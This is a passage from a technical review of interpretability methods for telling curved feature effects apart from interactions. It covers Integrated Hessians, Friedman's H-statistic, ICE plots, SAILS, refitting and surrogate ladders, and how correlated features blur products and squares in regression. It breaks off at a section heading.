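Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an augmented version of Integrated Hessians that first removes all single-feature effects and pairwise interactions, using the formula with four outputs, and assigns them directly. It then applies Integrated Hessians only to what remains. This gives the whole of P to the pair, but in the three-way product each feature still gets 1/9, although none has a main effect, and each pair gets 2/9. Three respectable methods therefore give scores of −1/6, 0 and 1/9 for the same absent main effect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also describe an alternative, Sum of Powers, which passes interactions among three or more features only to pairs and gives more to pairs with larger exponents. In the three-way product, it gives 1/3 to each pair and nothing to single features.

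The original tests of Integrated Hessians could not have revealed the split. In one of them, Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the sum of all ten products of five independent normal features, with coefficients between 10 and 1 in size. They then checked whether each method ranked the interactions correctly:

| Method | Products, across the dataset | Products, per prediction | Minimum and maximum, across the dataset | Minimum and maximum, per prediction |
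|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |

These are rank correlations, so halving every product would not change them. The dataset of products also had no main effects, so the comparison could not reveal scores wrongly placed on the diagonal. The Hessian's 0.008 is surprising, since multiplying the Hessian by the input values should recover each product almost exactly. The correlation is probably low because the comparison used the Hessian alone, which stays the same from one input to the next while the products change size and sign.

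In a second test, they replaced the interactions that each method ranked highest with noise, retrained the network and measured the increase in error. Integrated Hessians did about as well as a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index and better than the other methods. Its main advantage was speed. They estimated that the sampled Shapley index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 predictions with 500 features.

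Their language examples show how an interaction can come from a curve in a combined quantity. A sentiment model is 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" is negative, and using four negative adjectives instead of one raises its confidence only to 99.84%. Each extra adjective adds less than it would alone, so the interactions between the adjectives are positive even though every adjective is negative. Converting to log-odds doesn't remove the effect, since the log-odds rise only from about 6.3 to 6.4. The model seems to apply a flattening curve to overall negativity, which shows up as interactions when individual words are scored.

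### Friedman's H-statistic

Partial dependence is the average output at a given value of a feature, taken over the observed values of the other features. With independent features and after centering, it is the main effect from the functional decomposition. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic compares the partial dependence of a pair with the sum of the two single curves. *Feature Interaction* gives the formula

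H² = sum of (PD12 − PD1 − PD2)² ÷ sum of PD12²,

where the sums run over the data and all the functions have mean zero. With independent standard normal features, H² is 0 for C, 1 for P and 4/8 = 0.5 for T. Some software reports H instead of H², which makes T's score 0.71. Since L also has a score of 0, the statistic reveals nothing about curves. A second version compares one feature with all the others together, and divides by the variance of the whole model.

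The pairwise version can exaggerate trivial interactions because its denominator includes only the pair's own effect. In the model x3 + 0.01·P, H² for x1 and x2 is still 1, although the two features account for only 0.04% of the variance. *Feature Interaction* suggests also looking at the square root of the numerator, which is on the scale of the output.

H² can also exceed 1 if features are correlated. For example, (x1 − x2)², which is T with one sign reversed, has an H² of 0.5 when the features are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the denominator falls from 8 to 2 because the curves and the interaction partly cancel in the data. The numerator rises from 4 to 5, so H² is 2.5. For T, the same correlation lowers H² to 0.28.

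The calculation is also slow, since it can take 2n² model evaluations for a single pair of features, or two million for 1,000 data points. Sampling the data is faster but makes the result less stable.

*Feature Interaction* mentions another measure, by Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, of how much the importance of one feature varies when the other is fixed at different values. This measure can be zero even when the features interact, although the chapter takes zero to mean that they don't. For example, in the model 3·x1·x2, where x2 is either −1 or 1, the slope for x1 is −3 or 3. The partial dependence of x1 varies by the same amount in both cases, so the measure is zero even though the interaction reverses the effect of x1.

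### What the spread in a plot shows

A partial dependence plot for x1 in P is a flat line, because the positive and negative slopes cancel. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) gives a less extreme example from bike rentals. The hour of the day affects rentals differently on working days and days off, so the averaged curve fits neither well.

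Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots keep the curves separate. For each data point, the analyst varies x1, leaves the other features at their observed values and draws the resulting predictions. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines. A SHAP dependence plot is the plot described earlier, of a feature's Shapley values against its own values. The four small models look like this:

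| Model | Partial dependence of x1 | ICE curves | SHAP dependence plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = x1 + x2 | Straight line | Parallel straight lines | Straight line, no scatter |
| C = x1² + x2² | Parabola | Parallel parabolas | Parabola, no scatter |
| P = 2·x1·x2 | Flat line | Straight lines with slopes of 2·x2 | Flat on average, with more scatter away from zero |
| T = (x1 + x2)² | Parabola | Parabolas with their lowest points at −x2 | Parabola with the same scatter as P |

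In an ICE plot, only differences in shape indicate an interaction. The curves for C lie at different heights because x2² differs between data points, but they all have the same shape. Shifting all the curves to start at the same point removes the height differences, so any remaining spread comes from interactions.

Individual ICE curves can bend because of an interaction, even when the feature has no curved main effect. In x1²·x2, every ICE curve for x1 is a parabola, half opening upward and half downward, and their average is flat. The average shows the main effect and the spread around it shows the interaction, so an analyst needs both.

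Neither plot shows which other feature is involved in the interaction. Coloring the curves or dots by a second feature can help, but Herbinger and colleagues warn that patterns become hard to recognize when interactions are complex.

### Splitting the data into regions

Regional methods look for subsets of the data in which the individual curves are nearly parallel, then draw an average curve for each. One such method, GADGET by Herbinger and colleagues, splits the data repeatedly, like a decision tree, each time choosing the split that most reduces the spread due to interactions. An earlier method, REPID, did this for the partial dependence of one feature at a time. GADGET can find common regions for several features and also works with SHAP dependence plots and accumulated local effects, which average local slopes instead of predictions. In the same paper, Herbinger and colleagues introduced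 PINT, a permutation-based procedure for detecting interactions in any kind of model, which the H-statistic lacked.

Splitting the data into regions removes an interaction completely if the interacting feature has only a few values. Herbinger and colleagues generalize this regional approach in *GRANITE* and apply it to the term 3·x1·x2, where x2 is −1 or 1. Splitting on x2 gives effects of −3·x1 in one region and 3·x1 in the other, and no interaction remains in either.

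Interactions between continuous features are harder to remove by splitting the data. If we split the data for P at x2 = 0, the flat average becomes two lines with slopes of about −1.6 and 1.6. But the true slope still varies within each half, and 36% of the interaction's variance remains. Even the best division into four regions leaves 12%. A regional plot approximates a smooth interaction with a few steps, and the number of regions depends on how close an approximation the analyst wants.

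### SAILS

Heiß and colleagues designed SAILS to recover the shape of an interaction without dividing it into regions. It analyzes one chosen feature at a time:

1. Divide the range of the chosen feature into intervals.
2. For each data point, measure how steeply the prediction changes across its interval.
3. Within each interval, fit an additive model that predicts these slopes from the other features.

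Their example is the model x1³ + x2 + 0.5·x1·x2, where the slope for x1 is 3·x1² + 0.5·x2. Within a narrow interval of x1, 3·x1² is almost constant, so nearly all the variation in slopes is due to 0.5·x2, which comes from the interaction term. The curve x1³ affects only the average slope in the interval.

SAILS then tests whether each other feature helps predict the slopes. For those that do, it compares the fitted curves across intervals. If the curves are the same in every interval, the interaction is a straight line in the chosen feature, as in x1·x2 or x1·exp(x3). Heiß and colleagues call this type "linear". If the curves have the same shape but different sizes, the interaction is a product of two single-feature functions, such as x1²·x4. Otherwise it has some other form, such as sin(π·x1·x6). Adding up the slopes across intervals gives a plot of the interaction.

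Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on known functions with nine features, of which five interacted with the chosen one and three were noise. Each test used 1,000 data points and 30 repetitions. With independent features and only pairwise interactions, SAILS found all the interacting features with very few false alarms and classified every interaction type correctly. It also did not flag a noise feature correlated at about 0.85 with the chosen one, which is encouraging because correlation often creates false interactions.

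Identifying the type of interaction was less robust. When features were correlated, the check for straight-line interactions still worked, but the check for products did not, and SAILS couldn't compute the product check at all for one strongly correlated feature. Adding three-way interactions also made the product check less accurate, even for features not involved in them. Most errors were failures to recognize a simple form, since SAILS rarely reported one that wasn't there.

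The results for fitted models are harder to judge because nobody knows which interactions those models learned. A support vector machine and an unrestricted boosted-tree model explained almost the same share of variance in new data (81% and 80%), yet SAILS found mainly straight-line interactions in the first and none in the second. So two models can predict about equally well but differ in the form of their interactions.

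Heiß and colleagues also applied SAILS to a boosted-tree model of hourly power consumption in the Moroccan city of Tetouan, with solar radiation as the chosen feature. All six other features interacted with it, and none of the interactions met their threshold for a simple form. The plots still showed plausible patterns. Low radiation went with higher consumption during the day, when overcast skies make people switch on lights. High radiation combined with high temperature also raised consumption, probably through cooling. The approximate p-values were as low as 10⁻²⁵⁰, but they don't measure importance. The slopes come from a fixed model without random noise, so even a tiny interaction can look highly significant. Heiß and colleagues therefore treat the p-values only as a heuristic.

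SAILS doesn't yet handle classification. Its theory also assumes that the fitted curves approximate the derivatives of the true interactions. Heiß and colleagues support this conjecture with simulations but have not proved it.

### Which outputs also measure curvature?

The term x1²·x2, which bends in x1 without having a main effect of x1, is a useful test here. The table gives the main outputs for x1 with independent standard normal features, and with averaging over the data in place of a fixed baseline:

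| Output for x1 | L | C | P | x1²·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second derivative | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2·x2 |
| Centered partial dependence, or SHAP diagonal | x1 | x1² − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average slope in each SAILS interval | 1 | 2·x1 | 0 | 0 |
| H² with x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

Of these, only the second derivative can separate L from C at a single input, but it also responds to the bend in x1²·x2. Partial dependence, the SHAP diagonal and the average slopes in SAILS handle that term correctly, but an analyst has to examine them across the whole range of x1 to see a curve.

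Partial dependence also measures curvature, as the variance that remains after fitting the best straight line to the curve. This variance is 2 for each feature in C and T, and 0 for each feature in L and P. The H-statistic, the off-diagonal SHAP cells and the SAILS tests measure only interactions, so they can be zero whether the features' effects are straight lines or steep curves.

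## What can removing terms or refitting a simpler model show?

Instead of scoring a model as it stands, an analyst can remove something from it and measure how much worse the predictions become. Three different experiments fit this description:

- Disturbing a feature in a fixed model, usually by shuffling its values, shows how much this model relies on the feature.
- Deleting a term from a fixed model shows how much of the output that term supplies.
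- Refitting without a feature or term shows how much accuracy the learning method loses when it has only the rest to work with.

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning method, and in the process that generated the data. Refitting replaces the original model, so the results describe the learning method. According to *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the loss from refitting without a feature approaches a property of the data if the models fitted with and without that feature both approach the best possible predictions.

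### The three experiments on one model

Suppose the outcome is exactly T = (x1 + x2)², and a linear regression on x1, x2, x1², x2² and x1·x2 has learned it, with coefficients 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. With independent standard normal features, the mean squared error rises from zero to the values in the last column. The other columns give the corresponding values for the curve model C and the product model P.

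| Experiment | C | P | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle x1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Shuffle x2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Shuffle both | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Delete the product term | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Refit without x1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Refit without x2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Refit without either | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Shuffling x1 here means shuffling the original feature and recomputing its square and the product. Shuffling only the x1 column would change nothing, because its coefficient is zero. Shuffling either feature disturbs both that feature's curve and the interaction. The two single-feature losses for T add up to 24, but shuffling both features gives a loss of only 16. The overlap of 8 comes from the interaction, which both single-feature losses include.

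Each shuffling loss is twice the corresponding refitting loss. After shuffling, the model still responds fully to x1 but receives a wrong value, which adds further error, whereas a refitted model predicts the average over x1. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule that the shuffling loss is twice the variance counted by the total Sobol index when the features are independent, the loss is squared error and the model predicts perfectly.

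The overlap between refitting losses can serve as an interaction score. *iLOCO* (Little, Zheng and Allen, 2025) computes it by adding the loss without x1 to the loss without x2 and subtracting the loss without both. For T, the score is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4, the variance of P. The score is 0 for C and 4 for P.

Refitting for every pair would mean training many models, so Little and colleagues train thousands of small ones on random subsets of the rows and features. To estimate the loss without a pair, they average the models that left both features out. With 10,000 rows and 500 features, this took just over three minutes, while the H-statistic and Faith-Shap would have taken more than six days. The method also gives confidence intervals, which most interaction scores lack.

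A model fitted to x1 alone is also informative when compared with the refit without x1. For T, x1 alone reduces the error by 2, and removing x1 from the full model raises it by 6. If the features are independent, the difference of 4 is the variance of x1's interactions. Burk and colleagues consider fitting a single feature rarely useful, because it only measures the association between that feature and the outcome.

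### Deleting terms and grouping columns

Deleting the product term isolates the interaction in one step only if the features are centered. As shown earlier, a product of features with mean 3 also contains linear main effects. Replacing the term 2·x1·x2 by its average then produces a mean squared change in predictions of 76, of which the interaction accounts for only 4. Setting the term to zero raises that change to 400, because it also shifts the average prediction by 18. If the analyst subtracts 3 from each feature before computing the squares and the product, deleting the product produces a mean squared change of 4, which is due to the interaction alone.

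Squared terms need similar care. With standard normal features, if x1² is deleted from T, the mean squared change in T's output is 3. If x1² is instead replaced by its average of 1, the change is 2, which is the variance of the curved main effect. Deletion gives the larger change because it also removes the average.

When an analyst removes groups of columns, x1 and x1² clearly belong to x1, but the product belongs to both features. There are three ways to assign it, with these losses from deleting centered columns:

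| Product column goes to | Loss for x1's group | Loss for x2's group | Loss for the product's own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 only | 6 | 2 | – |
| Both features | 6 | 6 | – |
| A group of its own | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Assigning the product to x1 makes two interchangeable features look different. Assigning it to both features is right for measuring everything that depends on each one, but the losses from removing each feature's terms then overlap. Comparing curved effects with interactions requires putting the product in its own group.

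One-hot columns are a problem here too, because two values of the same feature can be scored as an interaction. When Little and colleagues applied their score to a dataset of car ratings, the pair "4 doors" and "5+ doors" ranked among the most important interactions.

A random forest has no list of terms to delete, so an analyst first has to decompose it into main effects and interactions. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures* (2022) computes importance separately for each part. In its example function, x1 + x3 + x2·x3 − 2·x2·x3·x4, ordinary SHAP importance ranks x1 and x3 equally. The decomposition shows that x1 acts only through a main effect, x2 and x4 only through interactions, and x3 through both. In a model of bike rentals, the working-day feature had two-way interactions but no main effect.

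### A ladder of refits

To compare curves and interactions by refitting, an analyst can train four models on the same data: a linear one, an additive one with curves, a linear one with product columns, and an unrestricted one. For T, these are the remaining errors with independent features and with a correlation of 0.5:

| Model | Error, independent features | Error, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
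| Linear | 8 | 18 |
| Additive with curves | 4 | 1.8 |
| Linear plus product | 4 | 1.8 |
| Unrestricted | 0 | 0 |

With independent features, adding curves reduces the error by 4 whether or not the product is already in the model. With correlated features, adding curves to the linear model removes 90% of the error, but adding them after the product removes only the last 10%. The same is true of the product. The order matters because squares and products of correlated features can partly replace each other.

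An analyst who fitted a linear model, then an additive one, then an unrestricted one would therefore credit curves with 90% of the improvement, while one who added product terms before curves would credit the interaction with 90%. Reporting both sequences shows that 10% of the improvement requires curves, 10% requires the interaction, and either could supply the remaining 80%.

The products-first sequence needs plain product columns. Adding a flexible function of x1 and x2 together to a linear model would not measure the interaction alone, because that function could reproduce all of T, including its curves. The comparison should also use new data, since extra columns almost always improve the fit to the training data.

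### Interaction constraints in boosted trees

Boosted trees allow a similar comparison without changing the learning method. A tree can make one feature's effect depend on another by splitting on both along the same branch. Since a boosted model adds up its trees, features that never appear in the same tree can't interact.

*Feature Interactions in XGBoost* (2020) describes interaction constraints in XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees. The user sorts the features into groups, and only features in the same group may interact. If every feature has its own group, the model is additive, and each feature's curve is a step function. The constraints don't find interactions, because the user has to supply the groups.

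Modelers can also constrain only some features. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* gives an example in which two features have additive effects and the others may interact in pairs. As expected, only the two additive features had SHAP dependence plots without vertical scatter.

Overlapping groups are more confusing. Suppose one group contains features 0 and 1, and another contains 1, 3 and 4. According to XGBoost's documentation, a branch that splits on 0 and then on 1 may also split on 3, which would allow a three-way interaction. *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (2023) reports that the source code and numerical experiments contradict this, and that no branch can split on all three features. Different branches of a tree can still use different pairs, but this creates only pairwise interactions. This behavior may change between versions of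 XGBoost, so an analyst who depends on it should check the fitted trees.

### Additive surrogates of a trained model

A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate a complex model's predictions. An additive surrogate keeps only the main effects, so the accuracy it loses roughly indicates how much the original model depends on interactions. *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Schmid, 2026) likewise proposes replacing the prediction function with a sum of simpler functions.

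Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, tested whether surrogates explain the model or the data. They generated data from an additive formula with strong curves and trained two neural networks on it. An additive model trained directly on the data had an error of 0.02. The larger network had an error of 0.14 and its surrogate 0.12, while the smaller network and its surrogate both had an error of 0.46. The surrogates reproduced the networks' mistakes, even though an additive model could fit the data almost perfectly. The larger network's surrogate was slightly more accurate than the network, possibly because it left out interactions that the network had wrongly learned.

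They also built a ladder of surrogates for a network that predicts bike rentals. These are the errors in predicting the actual rentals:

| Model | Root mean squared error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear surrogate | 1.39 | 1.93 |
| Additive surrogate | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Additive surrogate with pairs | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Original network | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Adding curves first reduces the squared error by 0.97, and then adding pairwise interactions reduces it by a further 0.60. Without also fitting a linear surrogate with product terms, we can't tell how much of that 0.97 the products could also have removed.

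For the same network, adding up the individual SHAP values for each prediction gave an error of 0.37, about the same as the network's own error. When Tan and colleagues averaged the values into one curve per feature, the error rose to 1.02.

They also observe that additive surrogates absorb part of the interactions. One of their test functions contains |x3| raised to the power 2·|x4|. Averaged over x3, this term becomes 1/(2·|x4| + 1), which appears as a sharp peak in the curve for x4. A functional decomposition also assigns this average to the main effect of x4. So when the features are independent, the surrogate should include it, and the surrogate loses accuracy only from what main effects cannot express.

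### Interaction strength and main-effect complexity

*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) proposes one measure for interactions and another for curved effects. Both start from main effects computed with accumulated local effects (ALE).

Interaction strength (IAS) is the share of the variance in a model's predictions that the sum of its ALE main effects does not reproduce. Computing it is like deleting all interactions from the model without refitting it. With independent features, IAS is 0 for C, 0.5 for T and 1 for P.

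Main-effect complexity (MEC) measures how far the main effects depart from straight lines. Molnar and colleagues fit straight segments to each curve until they explain 95% of its variance, and count the parameters this takes. They then average the counts, giving more weight to main effects with more variance. A straight line scores 1, and C and T score more. P has nothing to measure, because both its main effects are zero.

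IAS measures interactions and MEC measures how curved the main effects are, but they use different units. IAS is a share of variance, while MEC is a number of parameters that stays the same if every effect doubles in size. An IAS of 0.2 and a MEC of 4 therefore don't show whether interactions or curved effects matter more. To compare them, an analyst needs the variance of the curved main effects.

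The measures are still useful for comparing models. On a dataset of abalone (a sea snail), a support vector machine and a random forest had the same error, but IAS was 0.12 for the first and 0.30 for the second, and MEC was 1.0 and 1.7. On a wine-quality dataset, Molnar and colleagues searched for models that were both accurate and simple. Three of the results were:

| Model | Mean absolute error | MEC | IAS |
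|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| Boosted trees, depth 3 | 0.52 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Boosted trees, depth 8 | 0.41 | 4.2 | 0.64 |

The two tree models have similarly complex main effects, so the stronger interactions are the more likely reason for the last drop in error. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models also differ in the number of trees.

Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that IAS combines pairwise and higher-order interactions, and that MEC can be high even for a short decision tree. Correlation between features also affects IAS, because it causes ALE to move part of the interaction into the main effects. If the features in T have a correlation of 0.5, IAS falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Software such as scikit-explain can compute both IAS and MEC. Scikit-explain's *Feature Interactions* describes an IAS near 0 as a sign of a purely additive model.

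### A test for interactions

Neither IAS nor a drop in accuracy shows whether an interaction could be due to chance. Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, developed a test that works with any type of model. Its null hypothesis is that none of the features the analyst has chosen takes part in any interaction. If so, the model equals the sum of

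- the partial dependence function of all the other features together, and
- a separate partial dependence function for each chosen feature.

The other features may still interact with each other. The test compares the variance of the model's predictions with the variance of this sum. For T the variances are 8 and 4, and for C they are both 4. Dividing the estimated difference by its standard error gives a statistic that is approximately standard normal under the null hypothesis. The test requires no refitting. A second version uses the actual outcomes to test whether the interactions reduce the prediction error.

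Welchowski and Edelmann ran over a million simulated tests on linear models with five features. The false-alarm rate stayed at the intended 5% even when features were strongly correlated. With little or no correlation, at most 200 observations were enough to detect interactions about 80% of the time, but stronger correlation made detection less likely. With random forests, it took 200 to 300 observations when features were independent and 250 to 400 when they were dependent. Dependence also led to slightly too many false alarms in the random forests when the test covered two or three features at once.

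They attribute the loss of power in linear models to unstable coefficients, but correlation can also make the test miss an interaction even with unlimited data. For example, when x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.5, the predictions of x1² + x2² − 3.2·x1·x2 have a variance of 5, and so does the sum of the two partial dependence functions. The difference is zero despite the strong interaction.

A fitted forest is also rarely exactly additive, even if the process behind the data is. With enough test data, the test could detect tiny interactions that the forest learned from noise. The theory avoids this by assuming that the training set grows faster than the test set.

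Interactions can be statistically significant and still improve a model's predictions only slightly. In a boosted-tree model of Boston house prices, the test rejected the hypothesis of no interactions (p = 0.011), but the interactions of the six features it singled out reduced the squared error by only about 5%. That figure compares the full model with the same model after those interactions were removed, without refitting. A model refitted without them might have come even closer to the full model's accuracy.

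### Unrealistic inputs after shuffling

Shuffling one feature can create combinations of values that never occur. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women, and its predictions for pregnant men depend on how it extrapolates.

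In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. In random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked these two above three other features with the same weight, and often above one with a larger weight. Linear regression ranked them correctly. The incorrect ranking therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

Extrapolation can also create interactions. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on data in which x1 and x2 were strongly correlated but only x1 affected the outcome. Within the range of the data, the predictions depended almost entirely on x1. In regions without data, where one feature is high and the other low, they also depended on x2. The effect of x2 varied with x1, although the true model had no interaction.

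One reply is that this is how the model behaves. Langbein and colleagues count permutation importance among the methods that are true to the model, since it shows what the model does with any input. That is a good defense for an auditor who expects unusual inputs, but a weak one for someone who wants to know what drives the predictions in ordinary use.

Another reply is to shuffle more carefully, using conditional methods that draw new values of x1 that are plausible given the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues show that a common version, which predicts x1 from the other features and shuffles only the prediction errors, can still produce points outside the range of the data. Their version converts each feature to a normal scale, shuffles there and converts back. They prove that the new points follow the original distribution, but only if the features are jointly normal on that scale.

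### Compensation after refitting

Refitting avoids unrealistic inputs, but the remaining features can compensate for the missing one. For the sum x1 + x2, where the two features have a correlation of 0.9, refitting without one of them raises the mean squared error by only 0.19, while refitting without both raises it by 3.8. Conditional shuffling also gives correlated features low scores, because it can change each of them only a little.

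Burk and colleagues simulated an outcome of 2·x1 + x3 plus noise, where x1 had a correlation of 0.8 with an irrelevant feature, x2. The importance score of x1 was 3.7 times that of x3 when each feature was shuffled, but only 1.5 times when the model was refitted without each feature. Both ratios are close to what theory predicts. The shuffling score reflects how strongly the model responds to x1, while the refitting score reflects how much accuracy one would lose by no longer collecting it.

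Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features together as well as separately, since the joint loss can't be calculated from the separate ones. The interaction score of Little and colleagues already includes this comparison. For the plain sum above, the score is 0.19 + 0.19 − 3.8 = −3.42, and they interpret negative scores as a sign that the features are important but correlated. But a negative score doesn't rule out an interaction. For T with a correlation of 0.5, the separate losses are 7.9 each and the joint loss is 18, so the score is about −2.3 even though the model contains the product 2·x1·x2.

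## How do correlated features make curves and interactions look alike?

When two features x and z rise and fall together, their product x·z behaves much like x², because z is nearly a copy of x. A model can then use a product where the data contain a curve, or the reverse, and lose little accuracy. Psychologists and political scientists have argued for more than thirty years about how to handle this, mostly in regressions with a few features, but the arithmetic is the same for larger models.

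### How well squares can copy a product

Let x and z be standard normal features with correlation r. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, derive the quantities we need:

- x·z has variance 1 + r².
- x² and z² each have variance 2, and their covariance is 2r².
- x·z has covariance 2r with each of the squares.

By symmetry, the best copy of x·z gives both squares the same coefficient b. The remainder, x·z minus the copy, must be uncorrelated with x², which requires 2r = b·(2 + 2r²), so b = r/(1 + r²). The copy then has variance 4r²/(1 + r²). Dividing this by the variance of x·z gives the share that the squares reproduce, 4r²/(1 + r²)². König and colleagues show that the remainder averages zero at every value of x and at every value of z, so no other pair of single-feature curves could do better.

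Now suppose the true function is x², and an analyst fits a regression with x, z and x·z but no squares. The coefficient of x·z is the covariance of x·z and x² divided by the variance of x·z, which equals 2r/(1 + r²), even though z does not affect the outcome.

| Correlation | Share of x·z that squares reproduce | Coefficient of x·z if the truth is x² | Data needed to estimate a real interaction once squares are included |
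|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.20 | 1.04 times |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.55 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.80 | 2.8 times |
| 0.7 | 88% | 0.94 | 8.5 times |
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.99 | 91 times |

Including the squares in the regression is the obvious remedy, but the analyst then needs more data to estimate the product's coefficient with the same precision, as the last column shows. Only the part of the product that the squares can't reproduce helps to estimate that coefficient. Centering the features doesn't help, because these features already have mean zero.

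### The argument in psychology

In 1990, Lubinski and Humphreys tested whether mathematical and spatial ability reinforce each other in producing advanced mathematical skill. Shepperd (1991), in *Cautions in Assessing Spurious "Moderator Effects"*, describes their analysis of Project Talent, a large study of American students. Adding the product of the two abilities improved the prediction, which looked like an interaction. But when they compared the product with the squares of the two abilities, the square of mathematical ability was the best predictor in seven of eight samples and accounted for nearly all the variance that the product had explained. Both effects were small, each explaining less than 4% of the variance in every sample.

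Ganzach (1997), in *Misleading Interaction and Curvilinear Terms*, showed that omitting the squares can also reverse the sign of a real interaction. If the truth contains a·x² + b·z² + c·x·z, a regression without the squares gives the product a coefficient of

c + 2r·(a + b)/(1 + r²).

In one of Ganzach's simulations, a and b were 1, c was −1 and r was 0.7. The formula gives a coefficient of −1 + 1.88 = 0.88, and the estimated coefficient was significantly positive in all 500 simulated datasets, although the true interaction was negative. Omitting the product can also reverse the curves. When a and b were 0.7 and c was −2, both curves bent upward, but a regression without the product showed them bending downward in every dataset.

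Curves and interactions can also make each other harder to detect. With a and b at 1, c at −2 and a lot of noise, a regression with only the product detected the interaction in 3% of datasets, and one with only the squares detected the curves in 1%. When Ganzach included all three terms, these figures rose to 96% and 87%.

The same thing happened in real data on how many years of education 7,748 young Americans expected to complete. Ganzach predicted that the better-educated parent would matter more, which implies a negative interaction between the mother's and father's education. The coefficient of their product was +0.017 without the squares and −0.012 with them, and both were highly significant. The parents' education levels had a correlation of 0.67. For normal features with equal spread, the formula predicts that omitting the squares would raise the coefficient by 0.030, and it rose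 by 0.029.

In a second example, 29 clinicians judged 861 psychiatric patients from personality-test scores. Only one of six interactions was significant in a regression without squared terms, but three were significant after Ganzach added the squared terms. Adding the interactions to the regression also changed the curve for the schizophrenia scale from bending downward to bending upward.

These results seem to favor always including squared terms, and Cortina recommended in 1993 that researchers enter them before the product term. Ganzach agreed, partly because psychological theories usually predict only an effect's direction, not that it follows a straight line. Busemeyer and Jones also analyzed spurious interactions mathematically in 1983, and MacCallum and Mar returned to the problem in 1995.

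Shepperd had already objected that each extra term adds a chance of a false positive, that squares suffer from measurement error just as products do, and that almost any term becomes significant in a very large sample. Shepperd therefore wanted researchers to include squares only if they had a theoretical reason. Entering squares first also attributes to them all the variance they share with the product, which can hide a real interaction. At a correlation of 0.9, only 1% of the product's variance remains for detecting the interaction.

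In *Should Moderated Regressions Include or Exclude Quadratic Terms?*, Kalnins (2022) argues that squares can even create false interactions. Squares solve the problem when the regression is otherwise correctly specified, but Kalnins's analysis of published organizational research suggests that it often isn't. They can do harm partly because they leave so little of the product's variance unexplained, only 0.02 at a correlation of 0.9. An omitted influence on the outcome then needs a covariance of just 0.02 with this leftover part to move the product's coefficient by a full unit. Kalnins recommends reporting the regression both with and without squares, which at least lets readers see how much the results depend on that choice.

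### Estimators that select their own terms

The problem extends to control variables, which researchers usually add only as linear terms. Suppose the true model contains x2·z2, but the only product in the regression is x1·z1. If x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.5, z1 and z2 do too, and the other pairs are uncorrelated, then x1·z1 picks up a quarter of the missing product's coefficient, although the two products have no feature in common. In *Problems with products?*, Beiser-McGrath and Beiser-McGrath (2020) looked at 39 political-science papers with product terms and found that only ten also included product terms among the controls.

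Adding every square and product by hand soon makes a regression unwieldy, since ten features have 55 of them. Beiser-McGrath and Beiser-McGrath therefore tested three estimators that limit complexity automatically:

- The adaptive Lasso is a regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets weak ones to exactly zero.
- KRLS (kernel regularized least squares) builds a smooth surface out of bell-shaped bumps.
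- BART (Bayesian additive regression trees) adds up many trees and favors small ones.

They simulated yes-or-no outcomes that depended on three features, a, b and c, through linear terms and the terms a·b, a·c and b². The correlation between any two of these features was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and seven irrelevant features were correlated with them to the same degree. The sample size was 500, 1,000 or 3,000, with 40 datasets for each scenario. To measure an interaction, they moved one feature from −1 to 1 and calculated how much the resulting change in probability differed between another feature being at −1 and at 1.

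The three estimators rarely reported interactions that didn't exist, but they missed many that did. When the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.75, the share of 95% confidence intervals for real effects that included zero rose from about 7% to about 90% for the adaptive Lasso, and from 12.5% to 70% for KRLS. At the higher correlation, both estimated the effects at only 55–65% of the size that a regression with the correct terms gave, and BART estimated them at almost zero. Increasing the sample to 3,000 observations brought the adaptive Lasso very close to the correctly specified regression, but KRLS still estimated only about half the effect.

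Beiser-McGrath and Beiser-McGrath recommend the adaptive Lasso on balance. The simulation favors it somewhat, because all the true terms were squares and products included in the Lasso's candidate terms. The results also show that a flexible estimator cannot recover information that the data lack because features are correlated. Finding no interaction between two strongly correlated features with such an estimator is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

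### Simonsohn and Hainmueller

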